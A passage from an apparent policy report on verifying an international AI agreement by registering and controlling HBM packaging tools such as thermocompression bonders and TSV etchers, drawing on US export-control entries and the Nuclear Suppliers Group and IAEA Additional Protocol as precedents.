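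Commercial databases have more detail. TradeInt's *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486* advertises shipment records with the exporter, importer, country of origin, quantity, weight and ports. But the importer may be a trading company with no factory, so toolmakers' sales records are better evidence of who bought the machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP used those records in *Selling the Forges of the Future* and found that Chinese state-owned enterprises provided most of the toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024.

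A treaty could require exporters and importers to add a few fields to the customs record:

| Extra field | How inspectors could use it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Distinguish an HBM bonder from a machine for ordinary packages |
| Serial number | Match export and import records, and follow the machine through resale |
| End user and installation address | Find the machine and check what it is doing |
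| New, used or returning from repair | Avoid counting the same machine twice |
| Date of installation, transfer or scrapping | Estimate how many machines are in service |

The serial number would do the most to fix the Singapore problem. If an etcher went from Malaysia to Singapore and then to China, the same number would appear in all three countries' records, so inspectors would count it once. If the records showed a machine leaving Singapore but never arriving in China, inspectors would have reason to ask the exporter where it went.

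Companies would object to publishing their suppliers and expansion plans, but the treaty body could keep the full records confidential and publish only totals. Collecting the information should be feasible for expensive tools, since BIS already requires installation reports under License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility. Factories and domestic toolmakers would have to report installation, scrapping and domestic sales, because these happen away from the border, where customs offices could not record them.

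## Defining a packaging tool by parameters, by name or by purpose

Customs offices can record an HBM bonder's serial number only after someone has decided which machines count as HBM bonders. A treaty list could identify them by measured parameters, by model or maker name, or by what their makers designed them to do.

| | Measured parameters | Named models or makers | Design purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
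| Who decides whether a machine is covered | The exporter, from test results | The body that writes the list | The exporter, from the machine's design history |
| How an inspector can check | Run a test and measure the result | Read the nameplate and serial number | Examine design files, stored settings and finished products |
| How the entry ages | Ordinary machines improve and cross the threshold; makers design around it | Each new model needs a new entry | The purpose lasts, but technical terms change meaning |

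Many entries combine these methods. 3B001.c.4, for example, covers machines "designed for" etching TSVs, but only if they also meet three numerical thresholds.

### Parameters

A toolmaker can classify a machine under 3B001.c.4 by etching test wafers, measuring the holes and comparing the results with the thresholds. The main advantage of parameters is that two engineers testing the same machine should get the same answer. An inspector could repeat the test in a factory, but the owner could lower the result by running the etcher at reduced power, so the inspector would also need the results of the acceptance tests done at delivery.

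Choosing the right parameter is harder than measuring it. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected several parameters it had introduced a year earlier. It deleted paragraph 3B001.d.11, explaining that the parameters there did not control the intended equipment, whereas those in three other paragraphs did.

Paragraph d.4 covers systems that make metal contacts and wires in several chambers. The 2023 version applied only to systems that kept the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert atmosphere as it moved between chambers. BIS removed this condition because the pressure during transfer varies from system to system and because it wanted to define the machines by their performance. It dropped a condition on chamber atmosphere from the epitaxy entry for a similar reason.

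A control that names a process can also miss machines that do the same job by a different process. Paragraph d.5 covers machines that deposit carbon hard masks, which protect parts of a wafer during etching, but only if the machines use plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition. In 2024 BIS added a paragraph to 3B993 for machines that use other kinds of chemical vapour deposition.

These repairs suggest that an entry should describe what a machine achieves rather than how it is built. The entry for TSV reveal etchers specifies how the machine is built, so an etcher that exposed the vias equally well with a single radio-frequency source would fall outside it.

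Nvidia's A800 AI processor is the best-known case of a company designing around a threshold. The October 2022 entry covered chips that combined high processing performance with a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, a version of its A100 with the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate from the entry and added a test of performance relative to chip area.

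Nvidia could lower the transfer rate and still keep most of what its customers wanted. A good parameter for a bonder would be one its maker could not lower without making the machine worse at stacking memory.

### Names

The US equipment entries discussed here do not name models. A list of named HBM bonders would be short, and a customs officer could apply it without knowing anything about packaging. Manufacturers could not dispute whether their machines were covered.

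However, such a list would need constant updating. Besi sells a thermocompression bonder, the 8800 TC advanced, with a maximum bond force of 250 newtons. Its newer model, described in Besi's *9800 TC next*, reaches 500 newtons, or 1,000 with an optional upgrade. A list that named only the 8800 would omit the more powerful machine. It would also not cover a bonder that a Chinese company built for its own use and never advertised.

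Names work better as examples than as definitions. BIS's entry for imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into a surface, has a note listing four kinds of machine it covers, but the entry can cover other kinds too. A treaty could likewise define bonders by parameters and attach a list of known models to help customs officers.

### Purpose

US law defines "specially designed", and nuclear export lists use the similar phrase "especially designed or prepared". Exporters use the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* to determine for themselves whether development gave an item properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the control list entry. Parts can be excluded from the definition on further grounds, but according to separate guidance from the bureau, this test alone determines whether a complete machine is specially designed.

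The test works best when the entry also sets a performance level. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* describes the thermocompression bonder of that name as "specifically designed for heterogeneous integration" (combining different kinds of chip). Elsewhere, ASMPT promotes the same family of machines as proven for 16-layer HBM. If an entry covered bonders "specially designed for stacking memory dies" but gave no numbers, the company could argue that the properties needed for HBM are equally useful for joining processors and so are not peculiar to memory.

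Inspectors could look at how a factory uses its bonder. According to Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the machine can store a separate bonding profile for each layer of a stack and send process data to the factory's computers. A stored recipe with sixteen layers would be strong evidence of memory stacking. But it would be evidence only of how this owner uses the machine, which the maker might have designed for several uses.

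The older bonder entry in 3B991 combines a purpose with parameters, and neither distinguishes HBM tools from other bonders. Besi's thermocompression bonder, accurate to 2 micrometres, meets the entry's 10-micrometre accuracy condition, but so do the ordinary machine in Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced*, accurate to 5 micrometres, and the general-purpose machine in Besi's *Datacon 2200 evo plus*, accurate to 7. Whether the entry covers a bonder therefore depends largely on the outdated phrase "hybrid integrated circuits".

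### A draft entry for HBM bonders

The following draft is the author's own, not a government's. It would cover thermocompression bonders for HBM that have all of these features:

1. Placement accuracy of 2.5 micrometres or finer, at three standard deviations (about 99.7% of placements).
2. A maximum bond force of at least 100 newtons.
3. A bond head that can heat up by at least 100°C per second.
4. The ability to handle dies 50 micrometres thick or thinner.

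The first two thresholds lie between the published figures for Besi's thermocompression bonder and those for its ordinary flip-chip bonder. A flip-chip bonder places dies face down, and an oven usually melts the solder later.

Heating rate matters because a thermocompression bonder has to heat and cool every die separately. Besi's machine has two bond heads and places up to 1,000 dies an hour, which gives each head about 7.2 seconds per die at full speed. At the published rates, it can heat by 200°C in one second and cool by the same amount in two. The laboratory bonder in *Equipment*, a page from the Hong Kong university HKUST, heats at 20°C per second, so the same rise would take ten seconds, longer than the Besi machine's whole cycle.

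The table also includes the hybrid bonder described in Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* and one of the newer Hanmi machines on DKSH's distributor page, *HANMI*. A dash means the product page gives no figure. ASMPT's maximum force comes from Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a company white paper from March 2026.

| Machine | Accuracy (µm) | Maximum force (N) | Heating rate (°C/s) | Thinnest die (µm) | Covered by the draft? |
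|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Besi thermocompression bonder | 2 | 250 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| ASMPT thermocompression bonder | 2 | 300 | – | – | Probably |
| Hanmi low-force bonder | 1.5 (option) | – | – | – | Uncertain |
| Besi flip-chip bonder | 5 | 50 | – | 50 | No |
| Besi hybrid bonder | 0.1 | – | – | 25 | Probably not |
| HKUST laboratory bonder | 0.5 | 200 | 20 | – | No |

The draft gives the intended result for the Besi thermocompression bonder and the flip-chip bonder, but it has two likely misses.

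One is Hanmi's newer design, which the distributor advertises for stacking dies with TSVs. The distributor lists "low force bonding" among its main features. If its maximum force is below 100 newtons, the draft would leave out a machine from the leading supplier of HBM bonders.

The other is the hybrid bonder, which is twenty times as accurate as the thermocompression machine but probably has no fast heater, because a furnace does most of the heating later. Lowering the heating threshold far enough to include it would make that condition useless, so hybrid bonders need their own entry.

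A definition based on parameters can also cover tools that aren't used to make HBM. Eitan recommends ASMPT's bonder for CPUs and GPUs as well as stacked memory. A company could buy the machine to package ordinary server processors, and no parameter would distinguish it from an identical machine in an HBM plant.

Die thickness does not distinguish the thermocompression bonders from the flip-chip bonders, because both have the same published minimum. If the drafters set the threshold at 45 micrometres, about the thickness of an HBM4 layer, the control could miss a tool capable of handling such dies. Besi publishes a minimum of 50 micrometres but offers to handle thinner dies on request.

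A better version would drop die thickness and bond force and keep accuracy and heating rate. It would probably cover Hanmi's low-force machine, if its heater is fast enough. A machine that only holds dies in place before they go into an oven might still not be covered, because its heater might be slower.

Neither remaining condition should be used alone. An entry based only on accuracy would include the bonder in I-Connect007's *ASMPT*, which is accurate to 0.2 micrometres but is aimed at optical components and small production runs. It would also include a research machine at NIST, the US standards agency, that is accurate to 1 micrometre and presses with at most about 4 newtons. High force and temperature do not identify an HBM tool either, since SEMI carries an announcement of a 500-newton bonder that heats dies to 400°C for work on power chips.

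The revised entry should apply to what a machine can do with all options installed and all software unlocked. Otherwise a maker could sell a bonder limited to 3 micrometres and later supply a key that restored its full accuracy. In its 2024 rule on software keys, BIS deliberately left unchanged its policies on keys that unlock dormant functions, which vary by product category.

An inspector could test placement accuracy by having the machine place marked glass dies and measuring their positions under a separate microscope. Besi supplies a kit for an accuracy self-check, but the inspector should not rely only on software that the owner controls. Measuring the heating rate would require a fast sensor on the bond head.

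Eitan expects HBM bonders to improve from under 2 micrometres to under 0.8, so the entry's accuracy threshold will still cover them. But ordinary machines are improving too. DirectIndustry's *Flip-chip die bonder Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM hS* lists a faster Besi model accurate to 4 micrometres. If flip-chip bonders reach 2.5 micrometres, only the heating-rate condition will exclude them from the entry.

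### Why a tracking list can be broader

Including a harmless machine does much less damage on a tracking list than on a denial list, and a simple calculation shows how much broader the tracking list can be.

Suppose a fraction *p* of some type of machine would end up making HBM in breach of a treaty. Covering the type is worthwhile if:

*p* × benefit of covering a relevant machine > (1 − *p*) × cost of covering a harmless one

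An older SemiAnalysis article gives the price of an advanced flip-chip bonder as about $450,000. Suppose that refusing a harmless sale costs the buyer and seller a combined $200,000, registering the machine costs $2,000, and stopping a relevant machine is worth $10 million. Refusing sales is then worthwhile if at least one machine in about 50 is relevant.

Registration doesn't stop anything by itself, so its benefit is smaller. If that benefit is a tenth as large, or $1 million, registration is worthwhile at about one machine in 500. The dollar figures are only illustrative, but registration supports a broader list whenever its cost falls by a larger proportion than its benefit.

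A tracking entry for bonders, again the author's own, could cover any automatic machine that places individual dies to within 5 micrometres, however it joins them. The table compares this entry with the revised denial entry.

| Machine | Denial entry | Tracking entry |
|---|---|---|
| Besi and ASMPT thermocompression bonders | Covered, if ASMPT's heater is fast enough | Covered |
| Hanmi low-force bonder | Covered, if its heater is fast enough | Covered |
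| Besi hybrid bonder | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Besi flip-chip bonders | Not covered | Covered |
| ASMPT bonder for optical components | Depends on its heating rate | Covered |
| Besi general-purpose bonder, accurate to 7 µm | Not covered | Not covered |
| HKUST manual bonder | Not covered | Not covered |

The tracking entry avoids both misses in the first draft. It would also reveal attempts to design around the denial entry. If a toolmaker reduced a bonder's accuracy from 2 micrometres to 2.6, the machine would leave the denial list but stay on the register, which would show a large order from a memory maker.

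The split between 3B001 and 3B993 could serve as a model for a treaty. For one kind of insulator deposition, 3B001 covers machines that work in openings narrower than 35 nanometres, and 3B993 covers those that work in openings up to twice as wide. A treaty could use a category like 3B993 for registration.

The larger list also suits the likely opponent, a well-resourced government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that such governments may try to cheat. They expect verification to define which chips count as "AI chips", as US export controls do, but warn that many small data centres could jointly carry out a large training run. Packaging controls have a similar weakness, because several slower tools might replace a faster one. ASMPT's optical bonder places 200 to 400 dies an hour, so three to five of them would match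 the output of one Besi thermocompression bonder, if they could do the same work.

Manual laboratory machines are a much smaller risk. If each die takes three minutes to place, stacking sixteen memory dies on a manual machine would take 48 minutes. Besi's machine could place enough dies for about 62 such stacks in an hour. Leaving manual machines out of the controls also avoids restricting universities' use of them. Drafters would have to say whether "automatic" includes semi-automatic machines such as the bonder in the University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding*, which is accurate to 0.5 micrometres and can press with 400 newtons.

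The drawback of a broad definition is the number of machines it covers. ASMPT alone says it has more than 500 thermocompression bonders in mass production worldwide, and Hanmi has a much larger share of the HBM market. A register of thermocompression bonders would therefore probably hold at least a thousand machines. Adding hybrid and flip-chip bonders could bring the total to many thousands, because flip-chip bonding is a standard method for ordinary processors.

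If the broad register held 10,000 machines and each needed two hours of work a year, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about twelve full-time jobs. Inspecting 5% of the machines would mean seeing 500 a year. A register of 1,000 would need about a tenth of that effort. If the budget were too small, drafters could tighten the tracking threshold to 3 micrometres, which would remove both of Besi's flip-chip bonders but keep the HBM machines.

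### A procedure for updating entries

Fixed thresholds can go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The computing power used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models would go from just meeting the threshold to using ten times that amount in about 20 months. The Act lets officials change the number but has no formula for updating it automatically.

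BIS can update its lists quickly because it does not have to consult the public first. Its December 2024 rule took effect about two months before the comment period closed. This gave buyers less warning, but it also led to errors in the regulations, such as confusing gigabits with gigabytes in the DRAM definition.

For a treaty body, the author proposes the following procedure:

1. The treaty describes each kind of tool by its function, and a technical annex contains the numbers.
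2. A committee of engineers from the member countries reviews the annex every year, or within 60 days if a member reports a new machine or a workaround.
3. The committee tests each proposed entry on a fixed set of machines, including ordinary ones, and publishes the false inclusions and misses.
4. A change to the tracking list takes effect after 30 days unless a third of the members object. A change to the denial list needs the support of three-quarters.
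5. In an emergency, the committee can put a named model on the tracking list for six months while it works out suitable parameters.
6. Owners have 90 days to declare machines that a new entry covers, including those they bought earlier.

Testing entries this way would probably have exposed the fault in 3B001.d.11, because BIS would have seen that the paragraph missed the machines it was aiming at. Testing would not have prevented the A800, which did not exist when BIS wrote the first threshold. The review in step 2 is for products like that.

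Companies might object that annual changes make planning difficult. A toolmaker could spend years developing a bonder, then find it on a new list soon after launch. A fixed review date would help, and most changes would affect registration, not sales. The emergency power would still leave some uncertainty, so it is limited to tracking and expires.

Open discussion would also give buyers time to stockpile, which is a serious objection to any change in the denial list. Putting a tool on the tracking list first would not prevent stockpiling, but inspectors would know where to find the machines.

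The data sheets also have gaps. Besi does not publish a bond force for its hybrid bonder, and ASMPT's product information has no heating rate. The committee would need to get these figures from the makers in confidence. It could publish only whether each machine passed, although competitors would learn something even from that. A toolmaker in a country outside the treaty could refuse, and the committee would then have to pay to use one of its machines or estimate the figures.

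The hardest objection is that governments may refuse duties that can change without their consent. China could see a new entry as an attack on its memory industry, and South Korea could see one as an attack on Hanmi. Letting a country opt out of an entry might persuade it to join, but its toolmakers could then sell unregistered machines. A compromise would let members opt out of new denial entries but not new tracking entries. Some governments would probably reject even that, because registration reveals where their factories are and how fast they are growing.

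## The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists as a model

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has two control lists, one defined mainly by purpose and the other mainly by measured parameters. Its 48 member governments, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, agree on common rules for nuclear trade. The rules are not legally binding, but each government commits to apply them through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the lists as Parts 1 and 2 of document INFCIRC/254.

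### The trigger list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts what its members may supply to countries without nuclear weapons. They may provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, only if the material is under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Safeguards are the records and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

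The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared". According to a 2000 United Nations document, 15 countries met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on what the phrase covered. This group, the Zangger Committee, still revises its list as technology changes, although its understandings have no status in international law, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026).

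India's nuclear test in 1974 led to a second group. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, explains that India got the plutonium from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Seven supplier countries, including France, which had not yet joined the NPT, began meeting in London in 1975. The group published its guidelines and trigger list in 1978.

Exporting an item on the trigger list triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The list covers nuclear material, reactors, and plants and equipment for processes such as uranium enrichment. Its entries consist partly of examples and have notes to help officials interpret them, so an unfamiliar centrifuge design can still fall under an existing entry.

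IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the conditions for supplying a country without nuclear weapons. The main ones are:

- The country has a safeguards agreement for all nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities.
- Its government promises not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive.
- Anyone who later receives the goods gives the same assurances.
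- If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments work out other checks. If the buyer refuses them, it lets the supplier take the goods back.

Under the first condition, which the NSG adopted in 1992, a country that wants to import even one centrifuge component has to open all its nuclear material to inspection, including material it produced with its own equipment.

### Iraq and the dual-use list

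Iraq belonged to the NPT but ran a secret weapons programme. It imported industrial goods that the NSG's guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the group's own history, describes this without naming Iraq. Reitmann names Iraq as the reason the group adopted Part 2, the dual-use list, in 1992.

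The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) defines dual-use goods through narrow technical entries, because these goods have ordinary industrial customers and a definition based on nuclear purpose would miss most of them. It limits the entries to items it considers "significant" and "controllable". The examples below come from its *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023). The group updated the list again in July 2025.

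| Item | What the entry covers | Use in a centrifuge programme |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency changer | Multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, at 600 hertz or more, with frequency control better than 0.2% | Driving the motors |
| Flow-forming machine | Three or more rollers, and suitable for computer control according to the maker's specification | Shaping thin-walled rotors |
| Rotor-forming mandrel | Designed for cylindrical rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 millimetres | Supporting the metal during shaping |
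| Maraging steel | Capable of a tensile strength of at least 1,950 megapascals, unless every dimension is 75 millimetres or less | Making rotors strong enough to spin very fast |

A frequency changer controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its power supply. Mains electricity is at 50 or 60 hertz, but at 600 hertz a simple two-pole motor can turn about 36,000 times a minute, which is useful for some machine tools as well as centrifuges. Frequency changers designed especially for gas centrifuges belong on the trigger list rather than the dual-use list. A treaty could divide bonders in the same way, with models designed for HBM on one list and general-purpose models on the other.

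A treaty body could apply two rules from the dual-use list to the bonder entry drafted earlier, without testing every machine. The NSG controls software and keys that raise an unlisted frequency changer to the listed performance, so a maker cannot avoid the entry by selling the changer locked and unlocking it later. For machine tools, the NSG lets a maker establish a model's accuracy by testing five machines and averaging the results. If the average falls just outside the threshold, the maker should confirm it again every 18 months.

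The NSG also revises its entries. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) gives a range for mandrels that ends at 400 millimetres, and by July 2023 the NSG had extended it to 650. In June 2017 the group stopped using an entry for heavy-water equipment because a wider trigger-list entry had made it unnecessary.

### Catch-all controls, denial notices and consensus

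Part 2 does not require safeguards for every sale. Officials assess the risk of diversion, considering the buyer's record and whether the goods suit the stated use. They should obtain a statement of where and how the goods will be used, and an assurance that the buyer will not use them for a nuclear explosive or in nuclear facilities outside safeguards.

In 2004 the NSG added a catch-all clause, under which members should require a licence for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear explosive programme. The clause depends on the forbidden activity being fairly clear. A clause covering unlisted tools for "dangerous AI" would be much harder to apply, because a bonder supplier cannot tell what software will run on the finished chips. A treaty could instead cover unlisted tools intended for undeclared HBM production, which the supplier is more likely to recognise.

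Members also notify each other when they refuse a dual-use export. If another member receives an application for the same item from the same buyer, it consults the country that refused before approving the sale. Otherwise, as Reitmann points out, a buyer could try one supplier after another. Under a similar rule for chip packaging equipment, if South Korea refused to let Hanmi sell a bonder to a Chinese plant, Singapore would have to consult Seoul before letting ASMPT fill the order, though it could still approve the sale. This would be a milder answer to the problem of rival suppliers than the MATCH Act, but it would work only if Singapore took part.

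The NSG decides by consensus, so any one of its 48 governments can block a change. Members have still managed technical work, including a review from 2010 to 2013 that produced 54 amendments to the lists. Political questions have been harder, and members have not agreed on whether to admit India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT. They have also become less willing to share information as relations between some of them have worsened.

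### Reporting exports to inspectors

The NSG does not check whether its members apply the guidelines correctly, and its lists alone give inspectors no information about trade. The IAEA receives some of this information through a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) traces the reform largely to the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. Countries may choose to conclude the protocol in addition to their safeguards agreements.

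A country without nuclear weapons that has the protocol in force must report exports of the equipment in Annex II. Each report identifies the goods and gives their quantity, the export date and where the buyer intends to use them. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm the details. If a country confirms that it received centrifuge parts but has declared no centrifuge plant, inspectors have a reason to investigate.

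Governments use export licences to decide whether a sale should go ahead, whereas reporting a sale helps inspectors understand what a country has. Mayhew stresses that the annexes are not meant to control transfers. The reporting duty therefore applies even to a sale that no government would have refused.

The drafters of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* based its Annex II on the NSG trigger list to avoid negotiating a new one. They did not include the NSG's dual-use list, so a frequency changer for ordinary industry would not normally appear in states' export reports to the IAEA.

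Annex I covers domestic work that does not appear in export records. It lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and requires a description of the scale of operations at each site. Annex I is the closest nuclear precedent for recording a sale of TSV etchers from AMEC to CXMT, because the machines would not cross a border. A packaging version could require declarations from each plant that makes HBM, TSV etchers or HBM bonders.

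A serious weakness of the annexes is that they have not been kept up to date. The IAEA's board can amend them on the advice of an expert group, but Mayhew found that it had not done so in the 25 years to March 2022. A committee set up in 2005 considered an update, among other proposals, but could not agree on any recommendation. Meanwhile, the NSG revised its own trigger list, so the list used for licensing no longer matched the one used for reporting.

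### Trigger and dual-use items in packaging

The table suggests how a treaty could divide packaging items between two lists of this kind.

| Item | Suggested list | Main reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | Trigger | AI processors are their main use | Some go into network equipment and consumer electronics |
| HBM thermocompression bonders | Trigger | Few companies buy them for anything else | Some models also package ordinary processors |
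| TSV etchers | Trigger, with numerical thresholds | HBM dies need thousands of vias | Camera sensors and interposers have vias too |
| TSV reveal etchers | Trigger | They work only on dies with vias | The same as for TSV etchers |
| Hybrid bonders | Dual-use at first | Most current HBM uses solder | They may have to move to the trigger list with HBM5 |
| Grinders | Dual-use | HBM needs very thin dies | Many other chipmakers need them |
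| Dicing saws | Dual-use, but a weak candidate | Every HBM line has to cut wafers | No obvious parameter identifies an HBM saw |
| Polishers | Probably neither | A Chinese company already supplies HBM lines | Leaving them out loses some information |

HBM stacks are the closest equivalent of nuclear material, because inspectors would have to count them. The machines that stack memory and make vias are more like centrifuges or reprocessing equipment, though none is as specialised as a centrifuge. "Especially designed or prepared" would therefore have to mean designed for either of those tasks, even if the buyer planned to make a harmless product.

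During the negotiations over the Additional Protocol, Richard Hooper, then a senior IAEA official, distinguished signs that prove a nuclear process exists from those that only suggest it. Tritium was good evidence that there was nuclear material somewhere, whereas beryllium had substitutes and was only suggestive. The same distinction helps in choosing the items for packaging. A wafer of DRAM dies with thousands of vias each is strong evidence of memory stacking, and a grinder next to it adds very little to that evidence.

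Grinders would probably meet the NSG's requirement that a listed item be significant, since nobody can build a modern HBM stack without thinning the dies. They are also fairly controllable while Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu dominate the market, but this could change if Hwatsing's new machine succeeds. The NSG's technical experts discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control, and those maintaining a packaging list would need to do the same.

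The table omits equipment and components for making bonders. These would be the packaging equivalent of flow-forming machines, which are on the dual-use list because they can make centrifuge parts. Precise stages, fast heaters and alignment optics could help PrecisioNext build machines that China could no longer import. A treaty that listed only complete machines would leave open the route that Iraq used. But these components have so many other uses that it could be harder to write parameters for them than for bonders.

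### A condition of supply to replace safeguards

Proposals for AI agreements already contain parts of a substitute for nuclear safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, most of which would register or track chips, but only two would control exports of chip-making equipment. Most therefore have something like the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material but lack an equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, though Koopmanschap and Barten's own scheme combines tracking with export controls. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to need a definition of AI chips, which would amount to a shared list of finished products.

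For packaging, the condition of supply could be that the receiving country accounts for all its HBM. The next table adapts the NSG's conditions.

| Condition for nuclear goods | Possible condition for packaging goods |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on all nuclear material in the country | Accounts and inspections for all HBM in the country, whoever made it |
| No use for a nuclear explosive | No use in undeclared AI chips or data centres |
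| The same assurances from later recipients | The same assurances from anyone who buys the stacks or machines |
| Other checks, or return of the goods, if safeguards fail | Other checks, or an end to parts and servicing and return of the machines |

Suppose CXMT ordered 20 bonders from Hanmi. South Korea would approve the sale only if China had agreed to declare all its HBM production, including lines that used Chinese bonders. Inspecting only the 20 new machines would be easier, but CXMT could use them for declared products and move its older bonders to a secret line.

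Toolmakers could make the inspections easier by building a sealed counter into each bonder to record how many dies it places. The NSG guidelines similarly ask suppliers to encourage plant designs that help safeguards. If a plant's bonders had placed 12 million dies in a year, they could have built at most a million twelve-layer stacks. If the plant declared 300,000 good stacks and 200,000 failed ones, inspectors would have to ask about the other 6 million dies. Some would probably be in unfinished stacks, but that would not explain half of a year's output.

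Under another NSG rule, suppliers transferring established enrichment technology should avoid sharing the design and manufacturing knowledge behind it and seek terms that prevent the buyer from replicating the plant. Hanmi could likewise install and service its bonders without giving customers the design files. This would slow imitation, though a customer could still take a machine apart to copy it.

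Under the NSG's approach, a country that accepts safeguards can normally expect to receive nuclear goods, and almost all refusals by NSG members have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. US controls on HBM, by contrast, presume denial for Chinese companies, however carefully those companies keep records. If the United States wants to keep China from making competitive AI chips, inspections will not achieve that. They would suit US policy only if the United States cared more about knowing where the chips are than about limiting how many China can make.

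### Volumes and product cycles

HBM is an ordinary commercial product made in large quantities. A 1% accounting error in China's estimated stockpile of 13 million stacks would be 130,000 stacks, enough for about 16,000 Ascend 910C processors before packaging losses. Tools are much easier to count. A register of thermocompression bonders might have about a thousand entries, which is a good reason to start with them.

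The number of licences a list requires also matters. Reitmann notes that in 2022 about 2% of the European Union's exports fell under export controls of any kind, and governments refused 0.04%. A packaging list limited to a few specialised machines could probably also cover only a small share of trade. Adding every grinder and saw would extend the controls to factories across the chip industry.

Nuclear procedures may be too slow for the memory business. According to *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*, a British government guide, some government assurances arrive within weeks and a small fraction take more than a year. The NSG sets no deadline. A power company planning a reactor may be able to wait, but a memory maker that waited a year for bonders could miss much of the market for an HBM generation. Governments could avoid most of the delay by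 giving one standing assurance for each approved plant, then reporting individual shipments.

Some list entries would become outdated faster than others. A minimum bandwidth density would continue to cover new HBM as it gets faster, and ordinary graphics memory is still far below the current US threshold. But an annex that listed only thermocompression bonders could miss the main tool for making later generations if it went unrevised for 25 years, as the Additional Protocol's did. The Additional Protocol includes a revision procedure, but nobody has used it. The NSG has shown that regular technical revision is possible.

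### Suppliers, China and the missing inspectorate

The analogy is strongest in the small number of suppliers. The London meetings began with seven countries, and a packaging group could also begin with a few. The main HBM makers are in South Korea, the United States and China, and the main bonder makers are in South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands and Japan.

The NSG itself would be the wrong group, however. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, which have important toolmakers, factories or packaging plants, are not members. A country can follow the NSG guidelines without joining, and Reitmann describes some major shipping hubs outside the group as models of good export control. But Taiwan's and Singapore's companies are central enough to packaging that they would also need a say in writing the list.

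China's position has no close nuclear equivalent. China would be the main buyer, a producer of HBM and tools, and a party whose consent the treaty would need. If it joined a group that decided by consensus, it could block the listing of bonders. If the others formed a group without it, China would have reason to regard their list as the work of a cartel, and its own companies could supply the tools the group restricted.

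In 2004 China justified supplying reactors to Pakistan by citing an exception for agreements that predated the NSG's 1992 safeguards rule. Other members objected that the document it relied on was not a supply agreement. Russia had made a similar claim for exports to India. A packaging treaty that allowed companies to complete old contracts would therefore need to require that each contract be dated and specify the goods and quantities.

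The Additional Protocol also treats countries unequally, letting those with nuclear weapons, including China and the United States, choose which of its provisions to accept. A treaty on AI could not copy this, because China and the United States are the two countries whose production and data centres matter most.

The IAEA already had inspectors when the NSG began, but no comparable agency can visit an HBM plant and check its accounts. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan handles its documents, the United States runs its information system, and Germany hosts its website. A packaging group could maintain a list as cheaply, but it could not verify a Chinese declaration without inspectors.

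Governments could start exchanging reports on shipments of HBM and bonders before an inspectorate exists, then give it those records later. The IAEA introduced voluntary reporting of nuclear exports in 1993, four years before its board approved the Additional Protocol. Governments would have to agree on the handover at the start, and it should include records of refused sales. The IAEA has long wanted the NSG's denial notices to help it spot suspicious purchases, but the NSG has not reached a consensus on sharing them because some members worry about the commercial information they contain.
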